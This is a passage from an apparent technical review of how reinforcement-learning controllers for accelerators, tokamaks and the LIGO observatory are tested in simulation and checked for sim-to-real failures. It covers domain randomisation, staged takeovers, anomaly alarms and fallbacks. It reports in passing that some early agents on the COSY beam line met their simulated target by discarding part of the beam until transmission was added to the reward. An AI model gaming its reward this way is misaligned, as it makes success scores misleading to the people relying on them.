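These rates do not apply to an accelerator or a tokamak, and they did not carry over even to other buildings. At an office and a second home, the team found no false clearances in 200 trials, counting reported completion, reported state and settled state. The relays there update their reported state only after the device confirms the change. The cameras at those sites could not time events shorter than a second, so the short-delay checks that had failed in the first home ended in abstentions. Tests on scientific instruments can still follow the same procedure of pairing each case, measuring the real outcome independently, and stating the conditions under which the verdict holds.

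The definition of a pass has to include two of those conditions, the time and the channel of measurement. They often make no difference in a simulator, because an action takes effect at once and the reported value is the true one, but they can change the result on an instrument. The power supplies at the Brookhaven ion source respond slowly, so the same setting could fail after 5 seconds and pass after 20. In Choi and colleagues' simulated tokamak, a faulty reading showed the stored energy on target when it was actually far below.

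A team that waits until after the run to choose the moment and channel can usually find a combination that passes. Even an honest choice of threshold changes the success rates a good deal. In their 2023 preprint, Kaiser and colleagues used a success threshold of 20 µm and reported simulated success rates of 88 per cent for the policy and 12 per cent for the optimiser. With the 40 µm threshold in the published version, the rates are 92 and 43 per cent.

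A usable definition of success for the five-magnet task might require the agent to bring the average error below 40 µm within 50 steps, with the beam inside the camera's view. The error would be averaged over ten camera images taken five seconds after the last magnet reaches its set value. The simulator would have to apply the same rule, including the wait and the screen's limited resolution.

A reading taken after the beam settles is the right choice when users will receive the beam minutes later, but it can't establish that the tuning was safe. The beam may have struck the pipe during tuning even if it ended on target, and only a loss monitor that records throughout the run would show this.

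## Testing an agent on many simulated versions of the instrument

Besides defining success, developers must decide which simulated machine the agent has to succeed on. The hidden state at ARES is unknown, so any single set of values for it in the simulator is almost certainly wrong. Developers therefore usually use domain randomisation, drawing the simulator's uncertain parameters at random for each run so that the agent encounters many versions of the instrument.

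### A new machine for every episode

For the five-magnet task, the procedure would go like this:

1. List the parameters whose true values are uncertain, such as the offset of each quadrupole, the beam energy and the angle of the incoming beam.
2. Choose a range for each parameter and decide how likely each value in it should be.
3. At the start of every training episode, draw one value for each parameter. Together these values define one version of the accelerator.
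4. Train the policy on many thousands of versions, so that it can earn a high average return only by doing well on most of them.
5. Freeze the policy and test it on versions that it has not met.

Kaiser and colleagues trained the ARES policy this way. The DIII-D rotation team applied the same idea to a simulator without adjustable physics by drawing one of 25 learned plasma models for each simulated discharge.

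The drawn values stay fixed for the whole episode because a real quadrupole doesn't move while the agent is tuning. If the simulator redrew the misalignments at every step, as it does measurement noise, they would act like noise too, and the policy could only learn to average over them. When they stay fixed, a policy that receives its recent moves and their results can infer something about the hidden state from how the beam responded.

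Awal, Hetzel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Injection optimization at particle accelerators via reinforcement learning* that the aim is for the real machine to look to the agent like one more draw. This works only if the real machine lies within the chosen ranges and the policy succeeds at that point in them. A high pass rate over the draws does not guarantee either condition.

### Passing 99 per cent of draws and failing on the machine

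For example, a developer might test an agent for the five-magnet task while varying two uncertain parameters. The developer draws the offset of one quadrupole between −0.5 and +0.5 mm, and the error in the assumed beam energy between −5 and +5 per cent, with all values equally likely. If the agent fails only when the offset is above 0.4 mm and the energy error is above 4 per cent, it passes 99 per cent of its tests, because a tenth of the draws meet each condition and a hundredth meet both.

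The real accelerator has an offset of 0.45 mm and an energy error of 4.5 per cent. The agent fails on it every time.

| Quadrupole offset | Energy error | Draws that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 to +0.25 mm | −2.5 to +2.5% | 100% |
| −0.5 to +0.5 mm | −5 to +5% | 99% |
| −1 to +1 mm | −10 to +10% | 91% |
| Real machine: 0.45 mm | Real machine: 4.5% | 0% |

The agent is the same in every row, and the simulated pass rate changes only because the developer chose different ranges. In symbols,

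pass rate over draws = ∫ p(ρ) q(ρ) dρ

where ρ is one version of the machine, p(ρ) is the agent's chance of success on it, and q(ρ) describes how often the developer draws it. If the real machine has fixed parameters ρ*, the chance of real success is p(ρ*), and q has nothing to do with it. If the real parameters vary from day to day, the long-run success rate is again an average of p, but this time weighted by how often each condition occurs on the machine. Developers rarely know those frequencies. They tend to choose q to be on the safe side, or because it makes training work.

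The example also assumes the two errors are independent. If heat in the accelerator hall raised both together, the combination that makes the agent fail could occur on a tenth of all days instead of a hundredth.

Random draws also reach the corners less often as the number of parameters grows. If a failure required five parameters to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once, only one draw in 100,000 would reveal it. A developer should therefore place some tests at the corners and report where the failures lie as well as how many occur.

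### Testing beyond the training ranges

Testing on new simulated versions drawn from the training ranges shows whether the policy can handle the ranges as a whole or only the versions it was trained on. It can't reveal a mistake in the ranges themselves, because training and testing both use them. The developer in the first row of the table believes that the energy error is at most 2.5 per cent, trains and tests within that limit, and sees the policy pass every test, but the real machine's error is larger. To have a chance of noticing the mistake, the developer needs a validation distribution that is wider than the training distribution and, where possible, based on separate evidence, such as records of past disturbances.

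Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used a separate set of conditions of this kind at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana. LIGO detects gravitational waves by using laser light travelling between hanging mirrors to measure tiny changes in the length of its two four-kilometre arms. The pressure of the light makes one tilting motion of the mirrors unstable, so a controller has to correct it continually. These corrections shake the mirrors slightly, and this control noise can hide gravitational waves between 10 and 30 Hz.

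The team trained a neural network to control this one motion in a linear simulator fitted to measurements of the observatory. After training, they tested the frozen policy under harsher conditions:

| Condition | Training | Validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of ground vibration, relative to a baseline | 1 to 5 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Frequency of the unstable motion | Within about 20% of the fitted value | Within about 20%, with the model's other natural frequencies varied as well |
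| Sudden pushes | None | Up to 100 counts (the control system's own unit) |
| Short bursts of oscillation, modelled on real glitches | None | Up to 100 counts, at 3 to 30 Hz |
| Extra delay | None | Up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds |

The real delay is about a millisecond, so the last test goes far beyond what the team expected. They looked at the reward, the control noise and the shape of the spectra to decide whether a policy was ready for the observatory, but did not use the results to predict a success rate. A neural network needs this testing more than a conventional linear controller, for which engineers can calculate how much the system may change before it becomes unstable. Buchli and colleagues had no such calculation for their policy.

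The team had also designed several optimised linear controllers whose predicted performance was similar to the policy's. In the disturbance tests, a burst of oscillation near the frequency of the unstable motion made an optimised linear controller react violently, while the policy reacted mildly. A score under ordinary conditions would have missed this difference. The team judged the linear designs unfit for the real observatory.

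They first tried the method on a smaller prototype at Caltech, where a mistake would do less harm. At Livingston, successive policies then controlled the mirrors for well over an hour in total. In the best run, on 5 December 2024, the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz fell from 0.79 to 0.025 counts, a factor of about 32. An earlier policy, which ran for 55 minutes in August, had reduced it by a factor of about four.

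The mirrors' tilt error rose from 11.3 to 33 counts, or from roughly 28 to 83 nanoradians, still well below the limit of 250. The reward allowed this trade-off because errors of around 20 counts still earned nearly the maximum reward. The policy's output was also less steady over time than the linear controller's, which could complicate searches for gravitational waves if the detector becomes more sensitive.

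The simulator left out the upper stages of the mirrors' suspension, which matter at low frequencies. As one would expect, its predictions matched the real spectra well at frequencies above 0.1 Hz and less well below. It also used purely Gaussian noise, although real ground vibration has occasional outliers. The real runs took place during normal seismic activity, so they support the simulator's accuracy near the middle of its ranges. They don't show whether the policy would still work under vibration at ten times the baseline, as it had to in simulation.

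### Choosing what to vary

At LIGO, the team varied the instrument's behaviour and the disturbances acting on it. Awal and colleagues dealt instead with an uncertain incoming beam at COSY, a storage ring in Jülich, Germany. A cyclotron feeds the ring through a 94-metre beam line, and the beam changes as the cyclotron's magnetic field drifts. Sometimes it arrives as several separate clusters of particles. Measuring the beam precisely enough takes so long that operators normally treat it as unknown and adjust the magnets until enough of it gets into the ring.

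The team trained a policy to set the last eleven magnets so that the beam reached a chosen position and size on a screen. For each episode, they drew new values for the incoming beam (its shape, angle, offset and number of clusters), the magnet strengths, the starting settings and the errors in the magnet readings. They also added noise to every observation. The policy received its last seven observations, which gave it a way to infer what it could not measure. The list of varied parameters didn't include the positions of the magnets. The parameters also stayed fixed within each episode, so the policy was never trained on a beam that drifted during tuning.

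On the real beam line, with no further training, the policy placed the beam an average of 0.19 mm from the target. Its average error in beam size was 0.7 mm, for target sizes between 2 and 5 mm. Size was harder to measure because the beam came in 20-millisecond bunches while the camera took a frame every 100 milliseconds. The policy lost none of the beam, whereas some earlier agents had matched the target in simulation by discarding part of it, until the team added transmission to the reward.

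In a separate comparison that used only the steering magnets, the policy was about as accurate as a human operator and took 17 minutes instead of about an hour. These tests measured how well the beam matched the target on the screen, not how much beam the ring then stored. The amount stored also depends on the beam's angle, which the screen can't show.

Awal and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing or simplifying one component of the agent at a time to see how much each contributed. They made versions without domain randomisation, without observation noise, without the record of past observations, and with a simpler network. On five steering tasks, removing domain randomisation increased the error most. This is direct evidence that varying the simulated machine helps, though five tasks are few. If each version was a single trained network, some of the differences may come from the random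 seed, as with the three ARES policies.

*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* randomised the measurements in a simulation of CERN's Proton Synchrotron, rather than the beam physics, which was already accurate. The synchrotron splits each bunch of protons into three on its way to the Large Hadron Collider. The three bunches are equal only if two phases and one voltage in the radio-frequency system are set correctly. Simulating one splitting takes three to four minutes, longer than the 30 to 60 seconds between test beams on the real machine. The researchers therefore simulated about 60,000 combinations of settings in advance and interpolated between them during training.

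To make the clean simulated profiles look more like measurements, the researchers scaled them to remove the effect of the number of particles, added Gaussian noise at the level seen in empty parts of real recordings, and shifted each record by up to 6 nanoseconds to imitate timing errors. They left out the forces that an intense beam exerts on itself through the accelerating cavities, the response of the measuring equipment, and variations in the beam arriving from the previous accelerator. The simulated recordings also lack the oscillations left over from earlier stages that appear in some real ones.

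The team built an image-reading network and two reinforcement-learning policies. The network estimated the errors in the settings from images of the whole splitting process. On simulated data held back from training, its phase estimates were wrong by less than 0.1 degrees on average. The policies used only the final bunches to correct the settings step by step, one for the phases and one for the voltage. Each policy succeeded in all of its 50 simulated test episodes.

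On the real machine, neither approach was reliable alone. The network's phase estimates could be off by a few degrees and its voltage estimates were unusable, while the policies struggled whenever the phases started far from their correct values. All of the simulated tests had used the same pre-computed data and the same artificial noise as training, so they could not have revealed these problems. (Fifty random episodes are also few. They would miss a failing corner that makes up 1 per cent of the draws about three times in five.)

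The network's rough estimate brought the phases close enough for the policies to correct the remaining error. Operators have used this combination since 2023, and it has started automatically since early 2025. In a stress test, the team changed the beam intensity and introduced errors in the phases and voltage, and the system restored the beam within a few steps each time. In three months of logged operation, it usually needed fewer than ten steps.

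One fault appeared only in operation, where the voltage policy sometimes settled on a poor setting. The team suspected that measured bunch lengths disagreed with simulated ones at certain intensities, so they retrained the policy without bunch lengths as an input. Randomising the bunch lengths more widely might also have worked, but removing an input that the simulator gets wrong is simpler if the agent works without it.

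### The conditions an agent meets during an episode

A table of randomised parameters can make an agent's training look broader than it was, as happened on the DIII-D tokamak. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies to hold the plasma in a chosen shape by reading magnetic sensors and commanding 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. For the first two policies, each simulated episode began with a central temperature between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts, an edge temperature between 10 and 300 electronvolts, and a level of impurities, all drawn at random, and with coil currents within 100 amperes of their recorded values. The simulator also added noise to the sensor readings at every step.

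But the simulator did not include the beams that heat the real plasma, so a plasma that started hot cooled during the episode, and the policies trained mostly at low pressure. On the tokamak, they kept the plasma's shape and centre within 2 cm of the target when the pressure was low, but the errors grew as heating raised the pressure. In one discharge, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. In another, a policy trained on a plasma heated only by brief 2-megawatt pulses controlled one heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts. Its errors were larger while the heating was on and disappeared after it stopped. The policy was the same throughout that discharge, which strongly suggests that the heating caused the larger errors.

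For the next two policies, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to four, and held them constant throughout each episode. The new policies therefore trained at high pressure for as long as at low pressure. On the tokamak they kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's centre. The better training conditions probably explain much of this improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the new policies also used fewer sensors, a different reference discharge and a larger set of starting plasmas.

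The vertical position of the X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, was still off by up to 4 cm, though its horizontal position was usually within about 0.4 cm of the target. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this error to the electric current near the plasma's edge, whose exact distribution they had not controlled in training. Scaling the temperature and density over a wider range would not necessarily have produced the right edge currents.

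The team argues that randomisation at least makes a controller's limits explicit, so a power plant could treat everything outside them as a fault and hand control to its protection systems. This works for quantities the plant measures, such as heating power, but helps little with the edge current if nothing measures it in real time.

### Wide ranges, fitted parameters and fine-tuning

Widening the range of simulated machines used in training makes it more likely to include the real one, but a policy that has to suit many machines may do less well on each. Xu, Bründermann and colleagues measured this effect on a version of the five-magnet task in *Beam Trajectory Control with Lattice-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained one policy on a single layout of magnets and another on layouts whose spacings changed every episode. They then tested both on the original layout and on models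 of two real accelerators, ARES and the Karlsruhe linac FLUTE. All the results come from simulation, and each is the smallest beam error reached in a trial, averaged over 100 trials.

| Policy | Original layout | FLUTE | ARES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on one layout | 43 µm | 154 µm | 92 µm |
| Trained on random spacings | 86 µm | 63 µm | 67 µm |
| Random spacings, then fine-tuned on the layout under test | 52 µm | 31 µm | 36 µm |

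Randomisation doubled the error on the original layout and more than halved it on FLUTE. Longer training might remove the extra error on the original layout, since both policies had 500,000 training steps and the one with random spacings had a harder task to learn. The policy trained with random spacings also did well on ARES, where one steering magnet sits between two quadrupoles, an arrangement it never met in training. A policy can therefore succeed somewhat outside its training ranges, although nobody could have relied on this before the test.

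Awal and colleagues suggest widening the distribution when randomisation is not enough. If a team does this after each failed run on the real machine, it is using those runs to calibrate the ranges, so it needs to confirm the eventual success on another day.

Widening the ranges does not help with an effect missing from the simulator's equations, which is one source of the model discrepancy discussed earlier. The simulator Xu and colleagues used, Cheetah, omits the repulsion between electrons, so no amount of varying the distance between magnets could produce it. The omission was harmless in this case. On FLUTE, the randomised policy's error was 60 µm in a simulator that includes the repulsion. General disturbances, such as the pushes and delays in the LIGO tests, offer some protection because nobody has to know the cause in advance, but they help only to the extent that the missing effect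 resembles them.

A team can measure its own machine instead of preparing the agent for every plausible one. In the earlier example, suppose the team measures the beam energy and narrows the error to between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent. When the simulated machines are drawn from that range, the agent's pass rate falls from 99 to 92.5 per cent. If a survey then puts the quadrupole's offset between 0.35 and 0.55 mm, the pass rate falls to 44 per cent. The rate falls because the tests now concentrate on conditions close to those of the real accelerator. The team can retrain the policy for those conditions before using any beam time on it.

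Measuring an instrument can be slow and disruptive. To fit their model, the LIGO team had to shake the mirrors while the existing controller held them steady. Shaking too hard can knock the laser out of resonance, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. The mirrors also take hours to reach a stable temperature, and their behaviour changes until they do. The team therefore fitted what it could and randomised around the fitted values. This seems the best general approach, because fitting avoids needlessly wide ranges, while randomising allows for errors in the fit and later drift. Since the model is incomplete, the ranges should also be wider than the fit's statistical uncertainty.

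Fine-tuning continues the policy's training on the target machine, and it is the only one of these methods that can adapt the policy to effects nobody has modelled. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 extra steps, or 2 per cent of the original training, cut the randomised policy's error by about half on FLUTE and ARES. They consider this practical on a real accelerator, but Santamaria Garcia gives a typical maximum of a thousand steps a day. At that rate, fine-tuning would take ten days of beam time, during which the policy would be trying uncertain actions on real hardware. The simulated layouts used for fine-tuning also didn't drift. On a real machine, the policy could adapt to that week's incoming beam and lose some of the ability to handle other conditions that it gained from randomisation. A team that fine-tunes should therefore freeze the new policy, repeat the simulated tests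 across the full ranges, and check it on the machine again after conditions have changed.

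## Detecting a transfer failure before and during operation

A policy that passes its tests on thousands of simulated machines can still fail on the real one. The team then has to find the cause, and if the agent is already controlling the instrument, an alarm has to detect the failure before it causes harm.

### What counts as a transfer failure

A transfer failure happens when an agent that succeeded in the simulator fails on a working instrument because the instrument behaves differently from the simulation. Other problems can look the same in the logs. An instrument fault, such as a stuck magnet, would usually spoil the existing controller's results too, so running that controller is a quick way to check for one. With an interface fault, the instrument works, but the software between it and the agent passes on a value in the wrong unit, an old reading or data from the wrong channel.

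A failure on the real instrument can also happen by chance. An agent that fails 5 per cent of its simulated runs has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least once in five real runs, even if its failure rate has not changed. Its chance of failing twice or more is only 2 per cent, so a second failure is much stronger evidence of a problem.

*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on MAST Upgrade, a tokamak at Culham in England. The team kept the tokamak's shape controller but added neural networks that estimate, nearly 200 times a second, how the plasma's shape responds to each coil. In discharge 54000, a protection system ended the experiment while the controller was moving the plasma's exhaust stream outwards. Other attempts at that shape in the same session had met a similar limit, so the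 team did not blame the neural networks.

In discharge 54002, the plasma reached the taller shape that the team had requested. At about 380 milliseconds it interacted with the nose, a part of the wall near the exhaust, and the controller lost the shape. The simulation run before the discharge had shown no such interaction, so this was a transfer failure. (A conventional controller might have failed too, because this shape is hard to hold on MAST Upgrade.)

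### Finding the cause

After a failed run, a sensible order is to check units and readbacks, replay the run in the simulator, compare predicted with measured responses, and only then question the policy. The early checks take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. For example, a measured response means little if a magnet never received its command.

According to Santamaria Garcia, an accelerator test facility needs synchronised timestamps, a complete log of commands and readings, and proof that the applied action equals the requested one. The control system of the Injector 2 cyclotron in Switzerland has separate channels for requested and measured values. In *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology*, Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues used the requested values for their agent's coil currents because the measured ones can be noisy or offset.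 This gives the agent a steadier input, but a coil that failed to reach its requested current would go unnoticed unless someone also compared the two channels.

A replay can test the software as well as the simulator. The team feeds the recorded readings to the original copy of the policy, which should choose the same actions as the deployed copy. Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this for MAST Upgrade in a companion paper, also called *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*. The two copies mostly agreed, but the coil currents they requested differed by a visible offset, because the replay tool applied one calibration to every input channel, whereas the real system calibrates each channel separately.

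To test the simulator, the team feeds it the recorded actions. If it reproduces the bad result, it models the machine well enough, and the earlier tests probably missed this case. If it predicts success, the machine and the simulator respond differently. (For an unstable plasma, the replay has to be split into short pieces.)

The next check is to move one actuator by a small known amount and compare the response with the prediction. The comparison should be made under matched conditions and after the response has settled. At Injector 2, the beam's phase took nearly 60 seconds to settle after a change of 0.05 amperes in the main coil, so an early reading would have understated the coil's effect. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares peak turn rates reached at different speeds. A real car's peak was 40 degrees per second, against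 208 in simulation, but its top speed was also less than half the simulated one. Dividing each turn rate by the corresponding top speed still leaves a difference of more than a factor of two, so speed explains only part of the gap.

Some causes of transfer failure can be isolated without running the real machine. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) reports a test that kept the same model of the hammer's motion but added the message delays of the real control software. The delays alone lowered the learned policies' success rate when the task demanded high precision.

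Retraining should wait until these checks are complete, because it can hide a fault. A policy retrained with a wrong conversion factor may learn to compensate for it, and then fail when an engineer corrects the factor. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) report that in one DIII-D discharge their policy missed the target for the X-point by 6.9 cm, compared with 2.8 cm in a simulator linked to the real control system. They suggest that the cause is an offset in the raw magnetic readings, which the conventional software already corrects. If they are right, recalibrating the readings would be better than retraining.

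### From simulated hardware to longer operation

Teams can find many of these faults earlier by giving the agent control in stages.

| Stage | Faults it can expose | Faults it cannot expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real control software, simulated hardware | Wrong channel names, units or limits; crashes; slow code | Errors in the simulated physics; unmodelled noise, settling and drift |
| Agent recommends, existing controller acts | Missing or unfamiliar readings; implausible recommendations | The machine's response to the agent's own actions |
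| Short takeovers at low risk | Wrong responses, instability, rough handovers | Slow drift, rare events, effects of full power |
| Longer operation | Drift, day-to-night changes, small errors that build up | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

*Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins* (Roussel, Miskovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual accelerator for the simulated-hardware stage of testing, with the same control interfaces, variable names and units as the real one. The LCLS X-ray laser in California uses a virtual accelerator for nightly tests of the software that connects an optimisation program to the machine.

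Such a copy can be incomplete. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a virtual control system whose variables are not linked, so changing one does not update the others. An agent could use every channel in that system correctly without showing that it can tune anything. The virtual version of the CLARA accelerator in England, described in *Controls Abstraction Towards Accelerator Physics* (2025), lets users set values that are read-only on the real machine. This helps with testing, but a script that relied on it would fail on the real accelerator.

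At MAST Upgrade, a set of eight neural networks took an average of 0.6 milliseconds per request on a development computer. In tests inside the full control software, updates came every 5 to 5.6 milliseconds, which was still fast enough for the planned experiments.

Marshall and colleagues then tested the networks on three real discharges. The conventional controller ran the plasma while the new software only recorded the commands it would have sent. These matched the commands from the original version of the networks almost perfectly. The match shows that the team had installed the software correctly, but not that the plasma would have responded well. A good agent can also look bad at this stage if it has an integral term, because its recommendations can keep growing when they aren't carried out.

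Takeovers test the response itself. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, first tried their policies at the end of discharges, to avoid disturbing other experiments, and kept the conventional fast vertical stabilisation on. In the next discharge they extended the takeover from 0.5 to 3 seconds and switched the stabilisation off partway through, with no visible loss of control. At MAST Upgrade, Amorisco and colleagues began by holding three shape parameters constant, then added deliberate movements, and then controlled six and later seven parameters. The nose interaction first appeared in the six-parameter discharge.

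The handover can itself cause problems if the two controllers command different coil voltages. On the EXL-50U tokamak, a team blended the two controllers' commands over 10 milliseconds, according to *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Controlon EXL-50U* (2026).

### An alarm on the machine's response

During operation, software can keep comparing predicted and measured responses at every step. Suppose an agent strengthens a quadrupole and a model predicts that the beam spot will shrink by 30 µm, but it shrinks by only 12 µm. If the model's errors normally have a standard deviation of 5 µm, this 18 µm error is 3.6 standard deviations, which would be rare on an unchanged machine.

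Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built an alarm of this type for a humanoid robot. A neural network trained on normal simulated runs gives an expected value μ and a spread σ for each sensor channel. If the measured value is o, the channel's score is

ℓ = ½ [ ln(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / σ² ]

An error of the same size therefore counts for more in a steady channel than in a variable one. The alarm sounds if any channel's score exceeds its highest value during calibration by more than five standard deviations, or if the average score over all channels passes a separate limit. For most tasks, the network reconstructs the current readings from recent ones. For walking at a set speed, it worked better to predict the next reading from the previous reading and action. This version is the closest to the quadrupole example.

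The alarm's limits depend on the runs used to calibrate them. If those runs are simulated, the alarm responds to the sim-to-real gap, which is useful for debugging. Calibrating on real runs makes constant differences from the simulator count as normal, so the alarm responds to new changes instead. However, any fault present during those runs also counts as normal.

Munn and colleagues calibrated the alarm on three one-minute real runs and then tested it on 78 others. Combined with a simple range check on each sensor, it caught 56 of 63 runs with deliberate faults, such as extra weight, delays and motor failures. It gave one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a ten-minute run. With so few normal runs, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 32 per cent. During installation, the system also revealed badly tuned wrist motors that had produced no error message.

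### An alarm on unusual observations

Software can also check whether the current observation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Separate limits on each reading are not enough, because readings often vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d takes this into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is their average in the training data. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each reading varies and how strongly the readings vary together. With a single reading, d is the number of standard deviations between that reading and its average.

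For two readings, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from average in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a beam averages 200 µm wide and 300 µm high, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 µm and a correlation of 0.8, so wide beams are usually tall as well. A beam of 220 by 340 µm is two standard deviations above average in both dimensions, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, d², is 4.4. A beam of 220 by 260 µm is also two standard deviations from average in each dimension, but it is wide and short, so its d² is 40. A limit of three standard deviations on each dimension would accept both beams.

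The alarm also needs a threshold τ. If two readings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a fraction e^(−τ/2) of normal observations have a d² above τ. With a threshold of 9.2, 1 per cent of normal observations would cause false alarms, and the short beam would trigger the alarm but the tall one would not. Real readings are rarely exactly Gaussian, so a safer method is to calculate d² for normal observations that were not used to find μ and Σ, and set τ at a chosen percentile of the results. The percentile has to suit how often checks are made, because at one check a second, a 1 per cent rate means 36 false alarms an hour.

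Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, use the Mahalanobis distance to decide when a learned policy should hand control of an accelerator beam to an adaptive controller. They tested this only in simulation. The policy sets the strengths of 22 quadrupole magnets and was trained with the magnets in fixed positions. The adaptive controller starts from the policy's recommended setting and uses extremum seeking, which needs no model of the machine but may be slow with so many magnets.

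Each observation describes the beam's size and slope in both planes at 4,000 points, giving 16,000 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces these to three. Its training pushes the three numbers towards independent Gaussian distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so d² is the sum of their squares. The policy acts when d² is at most τ, and extremum seeking acts otherwise.

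To test the distance, Saxena and Scheinker gradually moved one magnet by a metre. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for typical training beams and rose to about 5 or 6 with the move, although the network received no information about the magnet's position. How unusual these values are depends on whether the plot shows distances or squared distances. If the three numbers were exactly Gaussian, a distance above 5 would occur in about one normal beam in 65,000, but a squared distance above 5 would occur in about one in six.

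The study treats τ as a parameter to calibrate and reports no false-alarm rate. It leaves testing the complete switching controller to future work, so it shows that the distance responds to one large change, but not that switching improves the beam. A real beam line would also have monitors at far fewer than 4,000 points.

### Choosing a fallback

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) proposes a mechanism that chooses at each step between a learned policy and a fallback controller known to reach the goal, so that the combined system still reaches it. This depends on the fallback working in the conditions that trigger the switch. Anzalone's survey describes a simulated feedback system for the Large Hadron Collider in which one actuator was stuck. The conventional controller failed in every test, while a learned agent succeeded in a third of them, so switching to the conventional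 controller would have made the results worse.

Holding the last command can be unsafe. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2024) reports a test on China's HL-3 tokamak in which the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate when the coil voltages were frozen for 30 milliseconds. At an accelerator, by contrast, leaving the magnet settings unchanged for a minute is often harmless.

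If the fallback is reliable, a team can set the threshold by what share of failures it is willing to miss. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a power network. The method collects test states in which the learned policy does critically worse than a reference policy, and sets the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of them, such as 95 per cent. The false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless states also score above the threshold.

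A switch based only on the current reading can also flip back and forth. The fallback restores the beam, the observation looks normal again, and control returns to the policy that caused the problem. A waiting period helps prevent this. At Injector 2, the first protective trip returned the machine to its last good settings with a small change. A second trip within 15 seconds stopped the agent until the beam current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

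### Five configurations of one cyclotron

The Injector 2 experiment shows that a policy can fail to transfer even between two states of the same machine. In a cyclotron, protons spiral outwards and gain energy each time they pass through accelerating resonators. If the resonator voltage is lower, the protons need more turns to reach full energy and the turns lie closer together, which makes it harder to extract the beam without losses.

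*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on the real Injector 2 cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) during an 11-day campaign in April and May 2025. To limit the harm from mistakes, the team used a beam current of 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the 2 milliamperes at which operators set up each configuration. In some runs they pretrained the policy on a model fitted to past data. Every ten seconds the policy read 14 values, including beam phases and losses, and adjusted 12 small correction coils, the main coil and one resonator.

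| Turns | Active resonators | Starting point | Steps to a stable policy | Trips during training | Overnight run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 3 | Untrained | 535 | 21 | Not held |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on past data | 291 | 12 | Not held |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 turns | 1,117 | 51 | No trips, but losses rose |
| 89 | 2 | Untrained | 114 | 0 | No trips, low losses |
| 60 | 4 | Untrained | 217 | 4 | No trips, low losses |

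(The paper's own summary table lists the 89-turn run as pretrained, but its text says that the successful run started untrained.)

For the overnight runs, the team froze the policy and occasionally disturbed the settings at random. The policy corrected these disturbances, and no interlock tripped on any of the three nights. At 74 turns, however, beam losses rose slowly without triggering an alarm, and the team had to retrain the policy for half an hour the next day to lower them. The score still counted as a success all night. Losses had been below 1 nanoampere after training, but under the paper's formula they could rise by nearly 5 nanoamperes before the score failed, if everything else was perfect. Losses were low at 89 and 60 turns, where the team used a stricter limit, but those were different configurations, so the limit may not be the reason.

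Moving the policy from 73 to 74 turns took about 50 episodes of further training and caused the most trips of any run. Haj Tahar and colleagues conclude that policies do not generalise across turn numbers without adaptation. They also say that starting from an earlier policy shortens the adaptation, but their one reported transfer was the slowest run, and they report no run trained from scratch at 74 turns for comparison.

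Pretraining had mixed results too. The model trained on past data explained 99 per cent of the variation in held-out records. Pretraining with it sped up learning at 73 turns, but at 89 turns the pretrained policy was unstable and did worse than an untrained one. The 60-turn policy restored the beam within five steps each time at higher currents, up to 800 microamperes. However, the team had to reduce the policy's range of actions and step size at those currents, so the tests don't show whether it would have transferred unchanged.

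### False alarms and failures that look normal

When failures are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 runs have a real fault. A detector with the detection and false-alarm rates that Munn and colleagues measured would catch about 9 of the 10 faults, but it would also sound in about 66 of the 990 normal runs, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Operators may start to ignore the alarms. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable if each alarm only pauses tuning for a minute, but not if each one ends a tokamak discharge.

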